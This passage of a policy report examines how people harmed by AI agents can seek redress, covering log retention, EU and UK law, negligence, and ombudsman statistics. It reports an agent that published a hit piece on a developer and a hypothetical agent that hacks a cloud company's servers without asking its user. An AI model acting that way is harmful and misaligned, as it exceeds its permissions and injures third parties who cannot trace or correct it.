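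Shambaugh called the agent MJ Rathbun untraceable, and for a private individual it was, but an ombudsman might have been able to find its deployer. The deployer had used a GitHub account and models from several companies, so GitHub or the model companies might have held an email address or payment details. An ombudsman with powers over those companies could have asked for these records. However, the deployer may have given false details or lived abroad, and lawmakers might hesitate to give an ombudsman powers over companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing.

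Deployers can also destroy the evidence. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that MJ Rathbun's deployer deleted the virtual machine and server it ran on. If so, the best evidence of whether anybody ordered the attack is probably gone. Shambaugh had asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, but he could do little more without a legal power to have records preserved.

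*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. In the Birmingham bailiff case, the complainant bore it, because the investigator made no finding about the bailiff's behaviour without recordings. Applying that approach to agents would reward deployers for deleting logs. An ombudsman could instead assume the worst about a deployer who should have kept a log and did not. This seems fair to somebody who wipes a server after a complaint, but harsh on a landlord whose software supplier deletes everything after 30 days without telling him.

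Chains of agents spread the evidence across several organisations. *How to Count AIs* imagines one agent that starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and delegates work to several more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every handoff and giving each copy its own identifier, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. It also recommends deciding in advance which person or role will answer for the system. This may be the most useful measure for a complainant, because the ombudsman could then arrange a remedy without first working out which agent made the mistake.

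### Privacy and fuller logs

Every measure that helps an investigator also means storing more information about people, most of whom will never be part of a complaint. A full log of the landlord's agent might include his tenants' arrears, his passwords and the search results for every woman with that name. An employer that runs an agent may also use the log to monitor staff. Shi and DiFranzo take this objection seriously and reject the idea that companies should record as much as possible.

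They propose instead keeping one record of each action and giving different people different views of it. A developer might see detailed errors, while an auditor might see permissions and software versions. The woman would see only the action that involved her, the reason given for it, the organisation responsible and how to get it corrected. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs and that investigators be able to request fuller ones.

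This answers much of the objection, and ombudsmen are natural candidates for the fuller view because many already have a legal right to see confidential records. But limiting who can read the log does not reduce how much information the company holds, so a security breach could still expose all of it. Limited access also conflicts with one of the more promising uses of logs, searching them for other people the agent has harmed. An investigator doing that would have to read about many strangers who had not complained, some of whom might prefer that nobody looked.

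## What the law gives people harmed by AI agents now

If the woman in the landlord example finds out who sent the letter, she has several free ways to complain in Britain or the EU, but none leads to a body that must investigate her case and order the landlord to put it right. Data protection law comes closest. The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain, but mainly to inform regulators. Courts can award her money if she can afford to sue and prove her case.

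### Complaining under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has generally applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks whether products follow the rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the complainant does not need a specific interest in the matter. A stranger can therefore complain as easily as a customer, which is not true of most industry ombudsmen.

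Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, authorities must take complaints "into account" in their market surveillance and handle them under their own procedures. An authority may do more, but the article gives nobody a right to a decision, a correction or compensation.

People may also find it hard to tell which authority to approach. Amendments adopted in July 2026 (on EUR-Lex, the EU's legislation database) put the European Commission's AI Office in sole charge of two groups of AI systems, with some exceptions: those whose provider also made the underlying model, and those that are part of very large online platforms. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists Facebook among those platforms, so the AI Office probably oversees Meta's Muse when it acts there. The landlord's software more likely runs on another company's model, so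 a complaint about it would go to a national authority. Some countries have not finished choosing theirs, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes the AI Office's online complaint form. Complainants must give their names, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description. They receive a reference number. The office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit, but it does not promise to tell them what it decided about a complaint within its remit. By contrast, the office must answer within four months when a national authority formally asks it to look into a company.

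The AI Office can inspect premises, demand explanations and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. It can also order a company to keep data and documents, which could stop a provider from deleting an agent's logs. But it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so a victim probably could not get the logs from it for a lawsuit. Any fines go to the EU budget.

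A letter that claims a false debt may not break the Act. Most of the Act's detailed duties apply to uses it lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and debt collection is not on the list. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That might apply to a letter an agent writes to an employer, but enforcing it would fix the missing disclosure without correcting the false debt.

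Lawmakers intended the Article 85 complaint to supplement other remedies. The Act's explanatory preamble states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems (European Commission, *Recital 170*). How much Article 85 matters to a victim therefore depends on how good those other remedies are.

### Explanations and documents

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

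BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right to explanation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. Such explanations would help a rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination, but the right does not entitle the applicant to a new decision.

The right in Article 86 probably has no practical effect yet. It has formally applied since August 2026, but under the July amendments, the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a deployer can argue that no listed system is legally high-risk. For AI built into regulated products, the classification rules apply from 2 August 2028.

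The high-risk rules will cover a system that was already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Companies often replace the model inside an agent, so whether the rules cover older agents will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

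The delay also applies to two other duties that would help complainants. Deployers of listed systems will have to tell people when they use such a system to make or help make decisions about them, and will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

Article 86 also fits agents rather badly, because it is written for decisions that a deployer takes after getting an AI system's output. The landlord never made a decision about the woman, because he did not know she existed. A court might treat the agent's choice as his, but he could reasonably argue that it wasn't.

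Article 77 is more useful to ombudsmen than to individuals. It covers public bodies that supervise or enforce fundamental-rights law, and each country decides which of its bodies qualify. Ireland's list includes its public-sector ombudsman and its financial ombudsman. The original article let such bodies demand documents about listed high-risk systems. Under the amended version, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. Requests are no longer limited to listed high-risk systems. However, they can cover only documents that exist because of the Act, and few will exist before the high-risk rules apply.

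The amendments do not change any power an ombudsman already has to question a company directly, and they do not extend anyone's jurisdiction. Article 77 does not, for example, allow an ombudsman to investigate a private landlord if they could not already do so.

### Data protection in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful to the woman because it protects anyone whose personal data an organisation handles. Her name, her employer and her supposed debt are all personal data. She can ask the landlord what data he holds about her, where it came from and who received it, and he normally has a month to answer. His answer is free and gives her part of what an investigator would look for in the agent's action log. She can also require him to correct any errors in the data.

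The GDPR contains a version of the rule that would help strangers notice an agent's mistake. An organisation that obtains data about someone from a source other than that person must generally tell them no later than when it first shares the data with anyone else. The landlord should have told the woman by the time the agent wrote to her employer. But the agent had mistaken her for the tenant, so it might well have sent the notice to the tenant's address.

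Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can use such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can put their side, contest the decision and have a human step in.

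A stranger is better off than a customer on this point. The landlord might argue that his contract with the tenant made an automated decision necessary, but he has no contract with the woman, and she has consented to nothing. She would still have to show that picking her out as the debtor was a "decision" and that a letter to her employer was serious enough. The EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that a score can itself be a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling helps her somewhat, but it concerned a credit score rather than a letter.

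She can complain to a data protection authority for free under Article 77 of the GDPR, which is unrelated to the AI Act's Article 77. The authority must investigate to an appropriate extent and tell her the outcome, and she can go to court if she hears nothing for three months. The authority can order the landlord to correct or erase the data and can fine him. She normally has to sue to get compensation.

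The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. If the Toronto keyboard sale had happened in the EU, Robb could have argued that he was just selling his own belongings. If that argument had succeeded, the buyer might have had a complaint about Meta but not about him. But the Court of Justice held in 2003 that this exemption does not cover publishing someone's data to the whole internet, so it would probably not have protected MJ Rathbun's deployer.

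### The British version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and later loosened Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using data, including their own legitimate interests. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

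The woman therefore loses the advantage that Article 22 gives a stranger. A British landlord could argue that he has a legitimate interest in recovering his rent, even if he has no contract with the person his agent pursues. He would still have to tell her about the decision, let her respond, have a person intervene if she asked and let her contest the result. He could not avoid these duties by having somebody approve letters unread, because human involvement has to be meaningful.

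Since June 2026, British organisations have also had to give people a way to complain about the use of their data, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. If the landlord's answer does not satisfy the woman, she can complain to the data protection regulator. The regulator must tell her the outcome, but the Court of Appeal held in *Delo v Information Commissioner* (2023) that the regulator can close a complaint without deciding whether the organisation broke the law.

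Some experts doubt that these rights work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told Parliament that a legal analysis for the institute had found the routes for enforcing data and human rights would fail most people in most cases, because they were expensive and unlikely to succeed (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). He expected the 2025 Act to make this worse by allowing more automated decisions. This is strong evidence against relying on lawsuits, but it does not show how often a free complaint to the regulator gets an error corrected.

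In the same session, Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, described a Norwegian man who asked a chatbot about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children. The statement was plainly false and the man knew which company to blame, but Fong said the company had little to offer him. The man took legal action.

People may also struggle to know which regulator to approach. Britain has at least 13 regulators with responsibilities related to AI but none devoted to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

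### A customer and a non-customer in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer fairly easily won compensation for a chatbot's false advice. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Another page on the airline's website said he could not, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's online small-claims tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

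After *Moffatt*, deployers can't easily blame their software, at least in British Columbia. However, the decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. He also had a screenshot of the conversation and knew whom to sue. The woman in the landlord example has none of these advantages.

*Mobley v. Workday* is a better test for outsiders. Derek Mobley was not a Workday customer, but he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its recruitment software and was rejected each time. He sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, acting on their behalf, because they had handed it part of their hiring. In 2025 the judge allowed other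 applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

These rulings concerned whether the case could go ahead and did not decide whether the software discriminated. They suggest that someone can sue the company behind an AI system without being its customer. But Mobley could rely on discrimination laws that specifically protect job applicants, and he knew Workday's name because employers' websites had sent him to its platform.

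### Defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show only that the product was defective and caused the damage, and does not need a contract with the manufacturer or proof that it was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

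These rules would solve many of an outsider's problems if they covered more kinds of loss. They cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. They exclude property used only for work. They also exclude purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination, unless these result from damage that is covered. If the landlord's letter cost the woman her job or embarrassed her in front of colleagues, she could not claim for that alone, but she might have a claim if she developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder.

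The directive also applies only to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a landlord who only used the software would not be liable under it. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so people harmed by an agent running on OpenClaw may be unable to claim under the directive. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

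### Suing for negligence

An outsider who loses money because of an AI agent is usually left with an ordinary claim that somebody was careless. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, examines such claims in detail. It records discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

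In their main example, Alice asks her AI assistant to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud service that stores it is down for maintenance. So the agent hacks into the cloud company's servers and exposes other people's files. Some of those people later suffer identity theft. Alice had told the agent to ask before doing anything high-impact, and its written reasoning shows that it did not ask because she was asleep.

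The identity-theft victims cannot rely on the contract between Alice and the company that sold her the agent, because generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. In negligence, they would have to get past several obstacles:

- *Duty of care.* The group agreed that harm to outsiders was foreseeable, but doubted that the seller's relationship with them was close enough. Otherwise it might owe a duty to the whole world. Some members replied that a company with control over how an agent works should have its potential victims in mind.
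- *Cause.* The fault might lie in the model, the seller's safeguards or Alice's instructions. Some members thought it might be impossible to find out which.
- *Remoteness.* A court might find that hacking was too far removed from anything one could expect of an assistant that books classes.

The group also accepted that the agent might have caused the harm even though everyone involved took reasonable care. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims would then bear the loss. Members disagreed about whether strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, would be fair. Supporters thought it would spare victims the technical disputes, while critics feared it would treat careful and careless companies alike.

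Foreseeability is easier to show for the landlord's letter than for the hacking. Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, and pursuing the wrong person with the same name is an old problem in debt collection. The woman might also sue for defamation, which doesn't require a duty of care, because the letter told her employer something false and damaging about her. Either claim would still mean going to court, probably at a cost out of proportion to what she could win.

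Most of the group thought existing law could handle many cases, and saw proof and cost as the main practical problems. They suggested further study of simpler dispute forums, record-keeping requirements and legal presumptions in favour of claimants. The paper concerns Singapore's law and an invented case, but the elements of negligence are similar in other common-law countries.

### The United States

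In the United States, Congress had passed no general law on AI agents by early December 2026, and there is no national ombudsman for complaints about private companies. People harmed by agents must rely on state law and on older federal laws that cover particular sectors. For example, if a tenant-screening report confuses someone with a namesake, that person can dispute it for free under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the screening company must normally investigate within 30 days. Federal law also bars debt collectors from discussing a debt with most third parties, but the ban generally does not apply to landlords collecting their own rent. The Federal Trade Commission accepts reports from anyone but does not resolve individual complaints. In California, new privacy rules on significant automated decisions require notices, access to information and, in many cases, a way to opt out. Businesses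 already using such systems have until January 2027 to comply, and most small landlords will fall below the size thresholds.

### Free routes and where they run out

The table shows the best free route outside the courts for somebody in England, depending on who deployed the agent.

| Person harmed | Public body | Firm in a sector with an ombudsman | Other firm | Private individual | Unknown deployer |
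|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Public-sector ombudsman | Industry ombudsman, if also a customer | Data protection regulator | Data protection regulator, unless the use was purely personal | None |
| Customer | Public-sector ombudsman | Industry ombudsman | Data protection regulator, or a dispute scheme if the firm has joined one | Data protection regulator, unless the use was purely personal | None |
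| Affected third party | Public-sector ombudsman | Data protection regulator; industry ombudsman in a few cases | Data protection regulator | Data protection regulator, unless the use was purely personal | None |

When a public body deploys the agent, it hardly matters whether the harmed person is a customer. Mr X had no dealings with the Bath council over the car, and the ombudsman still took his case. Being a customer matters most in sectors with an industry ombudsman, because an outsider there usually has only a data protection complaint. The Financial Ombudsman Service is one exception, as it hears complaints from some people wrongly pursued for consumer credit debts.

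The data protection regulator is the main route in seven of the 15 cells, but it is a weak substitute for an ombudsman because it deals only with personal data and does not award compensation. If an agent deletes a small company's files or submits large amounts of bad code to a volunteer project, the harm may not involve personal data. In that case, all seven cells would change to "none", except where a firm had joined a dispute scheme.

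People in EU countries could also file an Article 85 complaint in many of these situations, but it would rarely be their best route because it gives them no right to an individual outcome. The dispute bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act handle only certain decisions by online platforms.

The last column is empty because none of these routes gives a harmed person the right to require an official to trace the deployer. She might be able to complain about the platform or model company that the deployer used, but only if that company itself mishandled personal data.

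England is setting up an ombudsman that private landlords will have to join. It is meant for tenants, so in the landlord example, the tenant who owed the rent could complain about the landlord's agent, but the woman whose employer received the letter could not.

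## Records and studies of public-sector ombudsmen

If a council rather than a landlord had deployed the agent that wrote to the woman's employer, she could have complained to a public-sector ombudsman. These offices' records show that few complaints end in a remedy, mostly because people complain too early or about something the office cannot investigate. Public bodies usually agree to the remedies that ombudsmen recommend, but this depends partly on how ombudsmen choose their cases and word their recommendations, and on political pressure that a private landlord does not face.

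### Three offices in numbers

The European Ombudsman investigates the EU's institutions and agencies. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) covers UK government departments and the NHS in England, while the Welsh ombudsman covers councils, health boards and housing associations in Wales. The table draws on the European Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025*, PHSO's *Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025* and the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). Percentages in brackets are shares of the complaints dealt with.

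| | European Ombudsman, 2025 | PHSO, 2024–25 | Public Services Ombudsman for Wales, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints dealt with | 3,490 | 37,454 | 4,145 |
| Investigated | 480 (14%) | 9,085 (24%) | 161 (4%) |
| Settled, resolved or given a recommendation | 255 (7%) | 1,009 (3%) | 568 (14%) |
| Compliance rate | 72% | 99.7% | 94% |
| Time taken | 5 months on average for an inquiry | 69% of cases that passed initial checks decided within 26 weeks | 10.8 months on average for an investigation |

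The offices differ in what they count as an investigation. PHSO's 9,085 investigations include short "primary" ones, and only 722 were detailed. The Welsh office investigates 4% of complaints but obtains some remedy in 14%, because it settles most of the remedied cases early, without a formal investigation.

A change of method can greatly alter such figures, as Australia's records show. The Commonwealth Ombudsman received similar numbers of complaints in 2020 and 2025, but recorded 4,745 of the 2020 complaints as investigated and only 495 of the 2025 ones. The office warns that this doesn't mean it is doing less, because it also refers complaints, makes preliminary inquiries and advises agencies. More than 4,000 of the 2025 complaints were also still open. The figures don't show whether complainants are now better or worse off.

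In 2025, 64% of complaints to the European Ombudsman fell outside its mandate, often because they had nothing to do with the EU administration. Complaints had risen 54% in a year, partly because AI tools sent people to the office. In October, the office stopped registering complaints that arrived by email and pointed people to an online form instead. The share outside the mandate then fell from about 67% to 47%. The form probably helped people understand what the office does, but some of the fall must come from no longer counting emailed complaints.

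Ombudsmen don't charge people to complain, but their investigations are expensive. The European Ombudsman's 2025 budget was €15.6 million, or about €38,000 for each inquiry it closed, though the money also pays for advice, publicity and work in 24 languages. The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) asked for £48.5 million in running costs for 2026–27, according to Beyond the Vote's *Main Estimates Memoranda for 2026-27* (2026), a summary of a parliamentary paper. PHSO expected to make 10,500 investigation decisions in 2025–26, which suggests a cost of very roughly £4,600 each. The payments it recommended in 2024–25 totalled £426,212, about 1% of its 2026–27 request, so the case for such an office has to rest mainly on apologies, corrected decisions and changed practices.

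Delay may matter even more for complaints about AI agents. Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026) reports that PHSO had 3,428 complaints waiting for a caseworker at the end of March 2026. PHSO forecast that without action the queue would pass 5,500 and people would wait more than a year. An agent's log could be gone long before then, so an ombudsman for AI agents would need to ask companies to preserve records as soon as a complaint arrived, before deciding whether to investigate.

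### From complaint to remedy

PHSO publishes enough detail to follow its complaints from the first check to a remedy. Each row below leaves out one more group of the complaints it decided in 2024–25. The order is illustrative, since the office does not check everything in this sequence.

| Complaints left | Number | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 37,454 | 100% |
| After removing complaints made too early | 12,829 | 34% |
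| After removing those outside its remit, too late or about a less serious injustice | 6,418 | 17% |
| After removing those withdrawn or closed for other reasons, such as a possible legal remedy | 3,358 | 9% |
| After removing those where it found no failing or injustice | 1,501 | 4% |
| After removing those where the organisation had already put things right | 1,009 | 3% |
| After removing those resolved by agreement, leaving cases with recommendations | 545 | 1.5% |

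The first check removes almost two thirds of the complaints as premature, because the person had not finished complaining to the organisation itself or, for a government department, had not gone through their member of parliament. Some of these people come back later and PHSO counts them again, so one grievance can appear as both a premature complaint and a successful one. Others get what they wanted from the organisation, or give up. Among complaints that were not premature, about 8% ended in a recommendation or an agreed resolution.

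The 545 cases produced 1,274 recommendations. They included 436 apologies, 353 improvements to services and 336 payments, which averaged about £1,270.

Many complaints never reach PHSO. The NHS received 256,777 written complaints in the same year, according to PHSO's *Our strategy 2026 to 2031*, while PHSO considered about 38,000 complaints, including those about government departments. Neither figure includes people who were harmed but did not complain.

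### Upheld out of what?

In March 2026 the ombudsman, Paula Sussex, told MPs that PHSO fully or partly upholds around 60% of complaints (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence* (2026)). PHSOtheFACTS, a campaign group critical of PHSO, objected that this figure applies only to detailed investigations, which make up less than 2% of decisions (Beyond the Vote (2026)). The group is right about the denominator, but it counts all other complainants as having failed, including the thousands whom PHSO had only told to complain to the organisation concerned first.

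Other British offices uphold even more of what they investigate. The Scottish ombudsman (SPSO) upheld 81% in 2025–26, but its *Statistics 2025-26* show that it closed only 163 of 6,075 cases at the investigation stage. The English local government ombudsman upheld 83% of 4,441 detailed investigations in 2024–25, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25*. Such rates mostly reflect how well an office picks out complaints with merit, and are a poor measure of how often public bodies make mistakes.

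Since April 2025, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) has scored NHS complaints out of ten. The score depends on how badly the complainant suffered, whether they faced a particular barrier such as a disability, whether the issue is of wider public concern, and whether it points to a systemic fault. PHSO investigated complaints that scored three or more until November 2025, when it raised the minimum to four because of demand. Rebecca Hilsenrath, the chief executive, told MPs that a patient in moderate pain whose operation had been delayed would be an example of a three. After the change, that patient could no longer get an investigation, although the hospital's conduct was the same.

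The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) decided in early 2026 to score complaints about government departments too. A complaint about a false debt letter from a department's AI agent would probably score low for severity. It might score high as a sign of a systemic fault, but only if the caseworker realised that the agent could have sent many similar letters.

### What counts as compliance

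PHSO's compliance rate of more than 99% is partly a result of negotiation, because the office seeks an organisation's agreement to its recommendations before it issues the final decision. Hilsenrath told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that the organisation itself generally drives the recommendation: PHSO asks what it will do to stop the problem happening again, and checks six months later whether it did so. This is not improper, and a hospital may well know best how to change its own procedures. But a high compliance rate is unsurprising if organisations mostly promise things they were willing to do. PHSO now wants to measure whether the service improved, which would be a much harder test.

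The European Ombudsman's *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2026) shows how far one office's rate can move with its definition. The office counts positive replies from EU institutions to its proposals. These are the results for cases it closed in 2024:

| Proposals counted | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| All 97 proposals | 72% |
| Solutions proposed during an inquiry | 89% |
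| Suggestions for improvement | 78% |
| Proposals in cases of public importance | 67% |

The office calls the response to its formal recommendations "disappointing" but gives no percentage. It must have been below the overall rate of 72%, because the other two kinds of proposal both did better than that. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reported only the 89% and the 78%. The numbers are also small enough that ten more positive replies would have brought the overall rate back to the previous year's 82%.

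An organisation that accepts a recommendation may not carry it out, so the Welsh office asks for evidence that it has acted. By that measure, 94% of the office's recommendations were carried out in 2025–26, but only 69% by the agreed date, up from 56% a year earlier. The report is inconsistent about whether the 69% is a share of all recommendations due or only of those carried out. If it covers only those carried out, about 65% of the total were on time. A correction that arrives six months late may be very little help to somebody whose employer has received a false debt letter.

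An organisation can also do what an ombudsman asked without putting the injustice right. PHSO had recommended that the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, review how it had handled two people's concerns. The commission carried out reviews, but PHSO judged that they had not dealt properly with the original failings and so the commission had not complied. The commission took the dispute to court and lost in March 2026. It then agreed to appoint an independent reviewer, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). A less persistent office might have recorded both recommendations as carried out after the first reviews.

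These rates give every recommendation the same weight, so a refusal in a case affecting millions of people counts the same as a hospital's failure to send one apology. In one case that affected millions of women, PHSO found that the government had been too slow to tell those born in the 1950s about the rise in their state pension age, and proposed payments of £1,000 to £2,950 each. The government accepted that there had been maladministration and apologised, but refused to pay. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026) summarises her disappointment.

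### Whether administrations change

An ombudsman may also hope that one complaint will protect people who never complained. Marc Hertogh's *Coercion, Cooperation, and Control* (2001), the best-known study of this, used case studies of Dutch agencies to compare how the national ombudsman and the administrative courts affected government policy. Hertogh concluded that the ombudsman's influence was potentially greater, even though agencies must obey the courts' judgments.

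He explains this by distinguishing two styles of control. A court exercises coercive control. It decides whether an agency broke the law, issues a binding judgment and then has little further contact with the agency. An ombudsman exercises cooperative control by discussing the problem with officials and trying to persuade them to change. Officials may learn more from that conversation than from a judgment, which they can obey narrowly by retaking a single decision.

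The comparison has an important weakness because the two bodies see different problems. The Dutch ombudsman generally cannot take complaints that an administrative court could decide. An agency may find it easier to answer letters faster, as an ombudsman might ask, than to change who qualifies for a benefit after losing in court. Case studies of a few agencies cannot show whether differences in how agencies respond come from the style of control or the kind of case. The study is also 25 years old, and in the later Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials largely failed to act on an ombudsman's early warning.

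Cross-country statistical studies cover more ground, but they measure outcomes further removed from everyday complaints. In *Conditional Decoupling* (2013), Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez studied national human rights institutions, a group that includes some ombudsmen, between 1981 and 2004. They tried to account for differences between countries that create such institutions and countries that do not. In the long run, countries that created them had less torture and similar abuse, but not better protection of civil and political rights. This is some evidence that bodies with weak formal powers can matter, but little evidence that an ombudsman would get a government department to fix a routine failure, such as not checking a date of birth.

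The offices' own cases give mixed evidence. In one that resembles an AI agent's mistake, the Student Loans Company, which runs Britain's student loans, failed to write off loans it should have cancelled because of a system error. Jennie Bradbury asked the company for years to fix hers, then complained to PHSO. The company eventually wrote off the outstanding loans, which affected around 4,000 students. But PHSO also published a report in 2021 on failures in medical scans, and has since fully or partly upheld 45 complaints about similar failings. The report clearly did not solve the problem, though nobody can say whether it helped without knowing how many complaints there would otherwise have been.

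Annual compliance rates can also miss changes that take years. The European Ombudsman completed a major inquiry into the European Commission's contacts with tobacco lobbyists in 2016 and praised the Commission's new safeguards in 2025. After nine years, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the inquiry.

### Should recommendations bind?

The pension case and the European figures both support the view that recommendations are too weak. In the pension case, the government accepted the criticism but rejected the expensive part of the remedy, and PHSO could only ask Parliament for help. In the European figures, institutions were least cooperative once a dispute had reached a formal recommendation. Under a purely voluntary system, complainants are least likely to get the recommended remedy when it is expensive or the organisation is determined to resist.

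Defenders of the voluntary system can cite Hertogh's findings and the 89% acceptance rate for solutions proposed during an inquiry. They argue that officials who face a binding order will call their lawyers, disclose less and fight over details. Sussex told MPs that she would rather not ask for new powers, because PHSO gets better results from a constructive relationship. Her view deserves some weight, since she deals with these organisations every day. But the 89% rate does not prove that cooperation causes acceptance, because easy cases tend to settle early and the cases that reach a formal recommendation are those where cooperation has already failed.

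South Africa offers evidence both for and against binding remedies. Its ombudsman, the Public Protector, found in 2014 that President Jacob Zuma should repay some of the public money spent on his private home. He repaid about 7.8 million rand only after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the Public Protector's remedies are binding unless a court sets them aside. Persuasion seems very unlikely to have worked. But binding remedies also give organisations a strong reason to sue, and courts overturned several of the next Public Protector's reports, partly because they contained serious errors. An ombudsman with binding powers probably has to investigate more formally, and so more slowly, to survive such challenges.

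Courts can also make an ombudsman's recommendation harder to reject without making it binding. In England, ministers may reject PHSO's findings, but the Court of Appeal held in *Bradley* (2008) that they need cogent reasons. In the Charity Commission case, the court accepted that it was for the ombudsman to judge whether the commission had complied.

The two sides are partly arguing about different goals. Cooperation seems better suited to changing how a large organisation works, because its staff have to design and maintain the change. Binding powers are more useful for getting a specific remedy for one person from somebody who refuses to provide it. The evidence does not show which would do more good overall. A proper test would need one office to make some of its decisions binding and others voluntary, preferably at random.

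### Deployers with no parliament above them

The compliance rates are the least likely of these figures to carry over to private deployers of AI agents, because a private landlord, for example, faces nothing like a special report to Parliament. PHSO can lay such a report if an organisation will not comply. It has done so only about a dozen times in ten years, but officials know that it can. Australia's Ombudsman Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) similarly provides for reports on agencies that fail to take appropriate action, and for special reports to Parliament.

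Cooperative control is also less useful with a landlord, who has little to learn from a single mistake by his AI agent. The pension case suggests that governments resist paying when a remedy would cost billions, but a small private deployer may not reply at all. In that case, a modest binding award would help more than discussion.

A company that sells agents to landlords would probably deal with the ombudsman repeatedly, as an NHS hospital does. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) often asks an organisation what it will do to prevent a repeat. That could work well for such a company, provided somebody later checks whether the agent still writes to the wrong people. PHSO already deals with some private companies. After a sharp rise in complaints about AJM Healthcare, which provides wheelchairs for the NHS, PHSO asked the company in writing to investigate the cause. But AJM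 depends on NHS contracts, so it has a public customer to worry about, unlike a company that sells agents only to landlords.

Cost is also a reason to investigate the software company rather than each landlord. If an investigation costs thousands of pounds, holding one for every landlord is hard to justify when the remedy is worth a few hundred. One investigation of the shared software could correct the fault for all of them, just as one student's complaint led to a correction for about 4,000 borrowers.

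PHSO's rule that people must first complain to the organisation involved, which removes most of its complaints, would also need to change. The rule is reasonable for patients because they know which hospital treated them. The woman in the landlord example may have nobody to complain to first, so an ombudsman for AI agents that kept this rule would turn her away at the initial check.

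## Records of complaint bodies that cover private companies

Complaint bodies for private companies can often issue binding decisions, which help when a company refuses to pay but not when it has run out of money. Most of these bodies accept complaints only from customers. Britain has made an exception since 2019 for fraud victims, who can complain about the bank that received their money even if they have no account there. This is the closest precedent for letting someone complain about a stranger's AI agent.

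### How the Financial Ombudsman Service decides a complaint

Parliament passed a law in 2000 that created Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service to settle disputes between financial firms and their customers out of court. Firms that need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, cannot opt out.

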